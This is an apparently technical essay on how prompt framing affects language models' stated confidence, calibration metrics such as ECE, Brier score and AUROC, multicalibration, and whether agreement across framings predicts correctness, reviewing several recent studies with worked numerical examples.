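Allen and Peterson compare a model that analyses data to a calculator. Different numbers should produce different results, but a calculator that returned 5 for 2 + 2 because the user needed it to would be broken. They also distinguish testing a model with different framings from a robustness check, in which analysts vary reasonable choices of method and may properly get different estimates. Changes to a prompt can be classified along similar lines:

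| What changes | Example | What should change in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The question's meaning | A botanist and then a cook asks whether a tomato is a fruit | The answer |
| The standards | A user wants the Sphinx's height to the nearest ten metres, then to the nearest centimetre | The answer |
| The evidence | A user adds the result of a blood test | The answer, as far as the evidence supports it |
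| The audience | A child and then an engineer asks why the Sphinx is wearing away | Only the presentation, such as the vocabulary and the amount of detail |
| The purpose | A user needs the same facts for a leaflet, then for a lecture | Only the presentation, such as the order and the emphasis |
| The layout or an equivalent wording | The answer options have numbers instead of letters | Neither, apart from the labels |
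| The user's wishes | A user hopes that the data will show a price rise | Neither |

One remark can make several of these changes at once. "I'm a doctor, and I think it's haemochromatosis" tells the model about its audience and gives it some evidence. A new purpose can bring new standards. A novelist and a hungry hiker who ask about the same mushroom should get the same estimate of the chance that it is poisonous. If that chance is 5%, the model can let the novelist's characters eat it, but it should tell the hiker not to.

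## What calibration means when confidence depends on the framing

One mushroom can't show whether a model was right to put the chance of poison at 5%, because the mushroom is either poisonous or harmless. To check the figure, someone has to collect many claims to which the model gave 5% and count how many were true. Calibration is this match between confidence and frequency. For answers, it requires that

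$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains calibration with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she forecasts.

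Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence or read off the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Some also use agreement among a model's answers as a confidence score. All three measures depend on a prompt, so a model's confidence, like its answer, exists only relative to a prompt.

### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers and gets four right, then states 60% confidence in the other five and gets two right. It is overconfident by 10 percentage points at the 90% level and by 20 at the 60% level.

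Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of this gap. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,|a_k - c_k|.$$

Bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, with accuracy $a_k$ and average confidence $c_k$. Here the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.15$.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

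$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2.$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better.

AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of these pairs and the same confidence in 10, so the AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 = 0.71$. Random ranking would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

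The three measures can move separately, as they do when the answers stay the same and only the stated confidence changes:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first five answers, 60% for the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% for the first five, 40% for the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious case from a simulation in which every answer to a question got the same confidence, based only on how hard the question was. This confidence could never separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, yet it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

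In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) had 16 models state their confidence in their answers to SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. The models were far too confident (average ECE 0.778), and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (average AUROC 0.490).

### Which framings to count

Each case in a calibration test is a question worded with a particular framing. The result therefore depends on which framings the tester includes and how heavily the tester weights each one.

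Suppose a model always states 70% confidence. It is right 80% of the time when users ask neutrally and 60% of the time when they ask leading questions. In a test with equal numbers of both, it is right 70% of the time and its ECE is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 10 points with every user who asks neutrally and overconfident by 10 points with everyone else. If $w$ is the share of leading questions, the pooled error is

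$$|0.70 - (0.80 - 0.20w)| = |0.20w - 0.10|,$$

which is zero only when $w$ is exactly one half. The overconfidence also falls on the users who most need correcting.

Pooling subjects can also hide miscalibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is too confident about academic citations and not confident enough about the capitals of US states. Its calibration could look perfect when averaged over both subjects.

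Calibrating the model under each framing separately would remove these errors, but it wouldn't make the model consistent. Suppose half the claims in a set are true. Under one framing, the model gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. Under another, it gives half the claims a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are true. The model is calibrated under both framings, yet its two forecasts for each claim differ by 40 percentage points. The 50% forecasts are much less useful, though not misleading. Their Brier score is 0.25, compared with a better score of 0.09 for the others.

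A model can also be consistent without being calibrated. If it states 80% confidence under every framing but is right 60% of the time under each, its expected calibration error is 0.20.

### What averaging removes

The Brier score shows exactly how disagreement between framings contributes to error. Suppose a model gives the forecasts $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ for the same claim under $n$ framings. Let $\bar p$ be their average, and let $o$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Each error splits into two parts:

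$$p_j - o = (p_j - \bar p) + (\bar p - o).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the framings produces a cross term, $2(\bar p - o)$ times the average of $p_j - \bar p$. That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j - o)^2 = (\bar p - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)^2.$$

The average squared error across framings equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. If three framings of a true claim produce forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average squared error is $(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25)/3 = 0.1167$. The average forecast is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09, and the variance is $(0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 = 0.0267$.

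Averaging the three forecasts removes the 0.0267 and leaves the 0.09. The average therefore does at least as well as a framing picked at random, but it can do worse than the best framing, which here has an error of 0.01.

Anyone can compute the variance without knowing whether the claim is true, but it doesn't measure the squared error of the average forecast. If the claim were false, the same three forecasts would still have a variance of 0.0267, but the squared error of their average would be 0.49. A model that gave 0.1 under all three framings would have zero variance, but its squared error on a true claim would be 0.81.

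Averaging forecasts across framings can also make them less calibrated. In the earlier example, one framing gave every claim 50% and the other gave 90% or 10%. The averages are 70% for claims that are true 90% of the time and 30% for claims that are true 10% of the time, so they are underconfident by 20 points. Their Brier score is still 0.13, better than the two framings' average score of 0.17. Replacing 70% with 90% and 30% with 10% would restore calibration, but working out those corrections requires a set of claims already known to be true or false.

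In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) converted each of a model's answers into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and similarly split the total variance into variance between paraphrases of the question and variance within each paraphrase. The share between paraphrases shows how much of the model's uncertainty comes from sensitivity to wording. They also compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases. Uncertainty scores based on the paraphrases better predicted whether an answer was right, and the answers were no less accurate.

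The paper calls this better calibration but measures it with AUROC. The result shows that the confidence scores are better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but it doesn't establish that the scores match how often the answers are correct. The mathematical justification also assumes that every wording is equally likely, which is only one way to weight the framings.

### Three standards for calibration

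A developer could require calibration under one standard prompt, on average over the prompts that users send, or within every group of framings.

A standard prompt makes results easy to reproduce and models easy to compare. But adjusting a model's confidence to match its accuracy under one prompt can make its calibration worse under others. Suppose a model always gives 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time on neutral questions but 60% of the time on leading ones. A developer who tested it only on neutral questions would raise its confidence to 80%, which would make it overconfident by 20 points on leading questions instead of 10.

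An average over users' prompts describes the product as people use it, which helps a company estimate how many errors to expect in total. But the average changes whenever the mix of users changes, and an individual user learns little from it about their own question.

Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to make predictions about people fairer. They worried about cases like a lender giving everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but members who would reliably repay still lose out because the probability is too low for them.

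Let $S$ be a group, and let $S_v$ be the cases in it that receive the prediction $v$. With $p_i^*$ as the true probability for case $i$, calibration on $S$ to within a tolerance $\alpha$ requires

$$\left|\,v - \mathbb{E}_{i \in S_v}[p_i^*]\,\right| \le \alpha$$

for every value $v$, apart from a small share of cases. Multicalibration requires this for every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so a single prompt could count as a medical question, a question in French and a leading question.

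The groups must be recognisable in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that its two sunny days got a much worse forecast than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known beforehand which days those would be. For a language model, "leading questions" is a reasonable group, unlike "questions that the model will get wrong", because the wording shows which questions belong to it.

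Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is achievable for any collection of sufficiently large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups. Their algorithm uses cases with known outcomes to improve its predictions step by step. It can also correct an existing predictor without increasing its squared error. But smaller groups need more data. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) points out that if every case had its own group, the predictor would have to give the exact probability of a right answer each time.

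If multicalibration were applied to the model that always gives 70% confidence, the model would give 80% for neutral questions and 60% for leading ones. Its confidence should vary with the framing because its accuracy does. A model that is calibrated under each framing can be equally confident across framings only if it is equally accurate across them. Users who ask leading questions can see from the lower confidence that the answers are less reliable, but the correction doesn't improve those answers.

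Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee consistency if the only groups are the framings themselves. The model that says 50% under one framing and 90% or 10% under another already meets that standard. Adding a group for the claims that get 50% under the first framing and 90% under the second would expose the problem. Nine in ten of these claims are true, so the model would have to raise its 50% forecasts to be calibrated on this group. Testers can identify the group in advance by running both prompts, so a demanding enough form of multicalibration does push a model's forecasts towards agreement across framings.

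### How much stated confidence moves

Small changes to the instructions often make little difference to a model's stated confidence. Xia and colleagues tested 11 models with ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer kept the same meaning, the standard deviation of stated confidence across versions was one or two points on two of their question sets. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two equivalent ways on 100 questions and found correlations between the two sets of scores of 0.84 to 0.88. A high correlation doesn't rule out a shift in level, though, since it would be perfect even if one wording raised every score by ten points.

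*I-CALM* (2026) compared the calibration of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, under five paraphrased prompt templates. Within each subject, the confidence intervals for the Brier score and the expected calibration error overlapped across templates. The model was noticeably worse calibrated on law and engineering than on most other subjects, so grouping questions by subject may matter more for this model than grouping them by template.

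Some of this steadiness is a weakness, because confidence that barely responds to the answer will also change little under a rewording. Xia and colleagues also measured how much confidence changed when the meaning of a model's answer to the same question changed. On the same two sets of questions, stated confidence scored 0.03 and 0.07, where a perfect estimator in their simulation scored 1.

Other parts of the framing have larger effects. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to answer in assigned roles. The models stated more confidence as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. They also followed demographic stereotypes, such as stating less confidence when assigned the role of a woman. These models are now old, but the result shows that a role can change a model's stated confidence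 without much changing its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also had the models estimate how many of ten questions they could answer, in a separate prompt from the one that asked for the answers. On expert-level chemistry questions, this reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 48.5% to 16.1%. On college biology, where Llama 3 was right 90% of the time, it increased that model's ECE from 1.4% to 17.1%. The separate prompt seems to lower confidence generally, which helps when a model is overconfident. Users also can't tell from a single estimate for ten questions which answers to doubt.

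A model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer. They placed the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. The difference in stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen 3 30B.

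In ordinary use, the fact that a model gave an answer is some evidence that the answer is right, because a model usually gives the answer it finds most probable. It was no evidence here, because the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer. The models' confidence was also incoherent. Only one option is right, so confidence should average 25% per option. Qwen 3 30B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.68 in its usual chat format, which is possible only if the probabilities it gave to four incompatible answers added up to far more than 100%.

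The scale on which a model reports its confidence matters too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models used very few of the numbers on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead made confidence somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model. Dai and Wang also warn that expected calibration error (ECE) becomes less reliable when models use so few numbers, because most of the bins in the calculation are almost empty.

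A model's confidence depends on the prompt even when it is read from token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They tested five open models on four sets of questions (20 combinations). The average token confidence was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models therefore looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

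The ranking also improved, with average AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. Most of this improvement came with an instruction to give only a short answer. Without that instruction, a model might begin with a full sentence, so the probability of the short answer partly reflects how the model would phrase its reply. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to the other, and they recommend setting any confidence threshold under the same prompt it will be used with.

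The models also stated their confidence in answers supplied to them. On trivia questions whose answers have several accepted spellings, switching from one correct spelling to another raised confidence by 11 points. Across all question sets, the models' confidence was only 6 points higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong one.

### Tests that reward guessing

Part of the overconfidence arises after pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions and found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 in base models and 0.22 in the chat versions of the same models, although the chat versions were more accurate. Most of the increase came from post-training and a smaller part from the chat format.

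Kalai and colleagues explain why base models start out fairly well calibrated. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so training tends to correct the mismatch. Lopez-Paz describes the opposite tendency when every training example has a single fixed label. The loss then keeps falling as the probability of that label approaches 100%, so training keeps raising the model's confidence even after it gets every example right.

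A calibrated base model still produces falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, its error rate on facts that follow no pattern is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most popular tests give no credit for that. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right. Under ordinary scoring, a guess earns $p$ points on average and declining to answer earns nothing, so guessing pays however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer instead costs $L$ points, guessing pays only when

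$$p - L(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, 75% when it is 3 and 90% when it is 9. The model should therefore decline more often as the penalty rises, even though its probability of being right stays the same.

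The test used SimpleQA questions and four of the leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when it did. All four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Negative scores also mean that the models were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9. Under the scoring stated in the prompt, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above those percentages.

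In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if its answers conflicted. GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy, the usual measure, would reject the change. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same procedure raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

But a stated scoring rule is part of the prompt, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that learned when to decline questions that come with a scoring rule could still guess when someone asks for a birthday without stating a rule.

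## How well agreement across framings predicts truth

If a model gives someone's birthday as 3 May under one wording of the question and 9 June under another, at least one answer is wrong. But it could also give the same wrong date both times. Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the model's answers agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

### What disagreement proves

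Suppose researchers ask a set of questions under two equivalent framings. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the model's error rates under each, and let $d$ be the share of questions on which its two answers differ. Every such question adds at least one error, so $e_1 + e_2 \ge d$ and

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

A model that changes its answer on 30 questions out of 100 therefore has an average error rate of at least 15%. The rate could be as high as 100%, because the model could have been wrong both times on the other 70 questions and given two different wrong answers to each of the 30. On yes-or-no questions, one of two conflicting answers has to be right, so the highest possible average is 85%. If the model never changes its answer, its error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%.

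Using more framings can raise the minimum error rate. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the model can't be right under a larger share of framings than the share that produce its most common answer. If 80% of framings produce answer A and 20% produce B, the error rate on that question is at least 20%. Two framings picked at random disagree with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and half of that gives a minimum of 16%.

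These minimums assume that the question has one right answer and that the model gives an answer each time. "Snake" and "reptile" are different answers to the question about the water moccasin, but both are true. A refusal also differs from an answer, but it isn't false.

Disagreement also doesn't show which answer to give up. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions in ways that kept the meaning but led other models into errors. They used only questions that the tested model had already answered correctly, so in every conflict they counted, the first answer was the right one. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 got 9.9% of these questions wrong when given one such rewording, and 26.0% wrong at least once when given five. If the failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 41%, so some questions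 seem much more sensitive to rewording than others. A language model judged whether each rewording kept the meaning, so some of the conflicts may come from its mistakes. Still, someone who tried only ordinary paraphrases would probably have found fewer conflicts, which makes a rate of agreement hard to interpret without knowing how the tester chose the framings.

### When disagreement equals error

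In some experiments, the disagreement rate has come close to the error rate as well as setting a minimum for it. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random details, such as their starting values or the order of the training pictures, and counted how often the two networks gave a picture different labels. If each network is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of pictures, the share on which they disagree can be anywhere from 0 to $2\varepsilon$. In practice it was close to $\varepsilon$. In one test on small photographs, networks with different starting values disagreed on 30.7% of pictures and were wrong on 33.7%. Counting disagreements requires no correct labels, so this looked like a way to measure accuracy without them.

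Jiang and colleagues proved that expected disagreement equals expected error if the networks, taken together, are calibrated. Their theorem allows any source of randomness, so randomly chosen framings can replace randomly trained networks. The confidence in an answer is then the share of framings that produce it. Calibration requires that answers produced by 80% of framings are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other share.

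Consider yes-or-no questions on which 80% of framings produce answer A and 20% produce B. Let $r$ be the share of these questions on which A is right. A randomly chosen framing gives a wrong answer 20% of the time when A is right and 80% of the time when B is right, so

$$\text{error} = 0.2r + 0.8(1 - r) = 0.8 - 0.6r.$$

The disagreement between two randomly chosen framings is 32% whatever $r$ is:

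| How often the majority answer is right | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 20% |
| 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 60% | 32% | 44% |
| 0% | 32% | 80% |

Only the second row meets the condition for calibration. The general proof works the same way: if a share $q$ of framings produce A, the disagreement is $2q(1-q)$, and calibration makes the error $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which is also $2q(1-q)$. Averaging over all values of $q$ extends the result to the whole set of questions.

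Calibration is hardest to achieve when every framing produces the same answer, because that answer must then be right every time. If a model gives the same answer under every framing for 60% of questions and is wrong on a tenth of those, these mistakes add six percentage points to its error rate without increasing the disagreement between framings.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on a new set of questions, someone has to check calibration on that set, which requires the correct answers the method was meant to replace. Anyone with those answers could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

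Calibration measured on old questions may not hold for new ones. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 image classifiers and found that calibration got worse as the classifiers disagreed more, and was worse still on pictures from a different collection. Framings carry a similar risk, because agreement that is well calibrated across neutral rewordings may not stay so once users add mistaken opinions to their questions.

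In Kirsch and Gal's experiments, however, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and calibration did not explain this relationship. Disagreement may therefore help separate reliable answers from unreliable ones even when it misestimates the error rate.

### Adding a neutral sentence

Wu and colleagues tested how well changing the context separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic before a question and measured how much the model's answers shifted. They call this measure cross-contextual consistency, or C3.

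GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences. The researchers told it to write 5 to 15 words on the question's topic, using different names and numbers, without supporting or contradicting the answer. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace came after a sentence about many tourists visiting an ancient castle. The researchers discarded any sentence that was too similar to one they already had. They also used a set of high-school statistics questions to check whether the sentences helped or misled the models. For all 26 models tested on these questions, the change in the number of right answers centred on zero, although individual sentences could still have had an effect.

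For each question, Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 with added sentences. They used random sampling both times, and a small language model decided which answers were the same. Let $p_k$ be the share of the original answers that were $k$, and $p'_k$ the share after the additions. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the printed formula for short answers amounts to

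$$\text{C3} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - p'_k)^2.$$

If every original answer is A and the added sentences turn 20% of them into B, the score is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.96$. If they turn every A into B, the score is 0.

If a model picks among ten answers with equal probability, both with and without the extra sentence, its distribution of answers stays the same. This formula therefore gives it a score of 1, the same as a model that always gives one answer.

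Some of the reported scores are also too low to have plausibly come from the formula. On SimpleQA, the calibration figures for Gemma 3 4B imply that its average C3 was at most about 0.24 and that its repeated answers to the original prompt matched each other at most 59% of the time. The formula could produce such a low score only if the answers to prompts with added sentences matched each other at least 93% of the time and never matched the original answers. The researchers may have used a slightly different formula from the one they printed. They also tried a simpler score, which measures how often an original answer matches a new one and is low for scattered guesses. On SimpleQA its AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.823 for C3, so the main result probably doesn't depend on the formula.

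The main comparison covered 16 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on six benchmarks. The alternatives were self-consistency, which is agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. A question counted as right if the model answered it correctly at least half the time. The average AUROC for each method was as follows:

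| Benchmark | C3 | Self-consistency | Paraphrase | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
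| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 separated right answers from wrong ones well on SVAMP but, on average, not much better than chance on high-school statistics. The statistics scores varied widely between models, with Llama 3.1 405B reaching 0.793 and nine of the 16 models below 0.55. The calibration figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered fewer than one statistics question in five correctly, which is worse than guessing among the four options. It seems to have done much better when it was also asked for its confidence, so the scorer may have missed correct answers given in an unexpected form.

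C3 had the highest average on every benchmark, but much of the signal was present without any change of context. On SimpleQA, self-consistency averaged only 0.031 less than C3 and beat it for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1. When Wu and colleagues replaced the tailored sentences with random text from the web, the average fell to 0.801. C3 improved calibration more, with an expected calibration error of 0.166 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.393 for self-consistency, when the scores were used as probabilities that the answer was right.

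The comparison with paraphrase deserves little weight. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrase is exactly 0.020 below that for self-consistency in all 16 models, and the calibration error is exactly 0.015 higher. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount in every model. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases do worse because they sometimes change a question's meaning, but we can't test that explanation with these figures.

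An AUROC also doesn't tell a user how likely a stable answer is to be true, since that depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose that a model gives stable answers to 90% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. If it is right on 80% of all questions, the chance that a stable answer is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = 0.92.$$

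If it is right on only 20%, the chance is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = 0.43.$$

Stability is equally strong evidence in both cases, but in the second case, most stable answers are still wrong. This matters for SimpleQA, where most of the models were wrong far more often than right. The average precision of C3 was 0.936 on SVAMP but only 0.389 on SimpleQA, which means that roughly two in five high-scoring answers on SimpleQA were right.

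### Stable wrong answers

To see where stability and accuracy come apart, Wu and colleagues averaged both measures over the 16 models for each question. They then divided the questions at the median of each measure, which produced four regions:

| | More stable than the median | Less stable than the median |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate than the median | Mastered | Brittle |
| Less accurate than the median | Biased | Unlearned |

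Many CommonsenseQA and HumanEval questions fell in the mastered region, though HumanEval also had a long tail of brittle ones. Most SimpleQA questions fell in the unlearned region. High-school statistics had many mastered questions but also a clear cluster of biased ones, which would help explain why C3 worked so badly there.

One of the statistics questions describes a city that raises the assessed value of every house by $5,000 and asks for the new standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. The standard deviation stays at $23,000 because every value rises by the same amount. A model that adds the $5,000 and answers $28,000 every time, with or without an extra sentence about statistics in the prompt, will look as reliable as one that always answers correctly.

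The method doesn't fully justify the names of the regions. Because the boundaries are medians, the models did worse on a question in the biased region than on a typical question, but they didn't necessarily all give the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues also suggest that brittle questions may have leaked into the models' training data, so that the models recognise the wording but can't work out the answer. That is possible, but a model could also be unsure of an answer and still usually get it right.

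### Neighbouring facts

A model that answers a question correctly every time may still get it wrong when the prompt includes misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after reading that several other assistants preferred him.

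Xu and colleagues thought that a fact would be more secure if the model also knew the facts around it. Someone who knows Viana's career is less likely to confuse him with another mathematician. They therefore built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions, and scored how well the model knew each neighbourhood. Let $p^*$ be the share of attempts in which it answers the main question correctly, and $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ the corresponding shares for the related questions. The score is

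$$S = p^* \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}.$$

If a model always gets the main question right and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is $1 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. If it never gets one of the related questions right, its score is zero.

The researchers then took questions that a model had answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. They added misleading context in which other assistants gave a wrong answer or discussed a similar but irrelevant person. Qwen 3's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the high-scoring group and 28.8% in the low-scoring group. In a version that reasons before answering, the falls were 11.3% and 22.6%. The other two models showed similar differences. The reasoning version also declined to answer more often in the low-scoring group, which seems sensible given the conflicting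 information.

This is evidence about how well true answers resist pressure. It doesn't show that neighbourhood consistency can reveal which answers are true, because the comparison used only questions the model already got right, and computing the score requires the correct answers to the related questions too. Someone without those answers could check only whether the model's replies fit together, and detailed, coherent false replies could pass that check as easily as true ones.

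### Comparing answers and comparing models

A user wants to know which of a model's answers to trust, whereas a company choosing between models wants to know which is more accurate. Consistency can help with one of these tasks and fail at the other. Suppose model X is right on 80% of questions, and that its agreement across framings is 80% on those and 50% on the rest. Model Y is right on 40%, with agreement of 100% on those and 70% on the rest. Within each model, the right answers have higher agreement than the wrong ones. But the average agreement is

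$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$$

for X and

$$0.4 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$$

for Y, so choosing the more consistent model would mean choosing the less accurate one.

Suppose that on every question, one model gives the same answer across framings 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. The first may well be the better model. But because its agreement rate is the same for every question, the rate can't help identify which of its answers are wrong.

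Forecasting provides the best-known evidence on comparing models. A forecast for 2028 can't be scored until then, but anyone can check today whether it fits with related forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires two wordings of the same question to get the same probability, which makes it a direct test of consistency across framings. A third concerns conditional forecasts:

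$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

If a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, it should put the chance of both at 20%.

They measured violations by the profit that a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives two parties a 60% chance each of winning an election that only one can win. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets that return a dollar if the party named on the ticket wins. It would spend $1.20 and get back at most $1, whatever the result. Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate market in which traders profit more from inconsistencies near 0% and 100%. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $n$, the guaranteed profit is

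$$V = -2 \ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)n}\right),$$

which is zero when $p + n = 1$. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which they chose as the threshold for a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed on 58% of such pairs taken from prediction markets.

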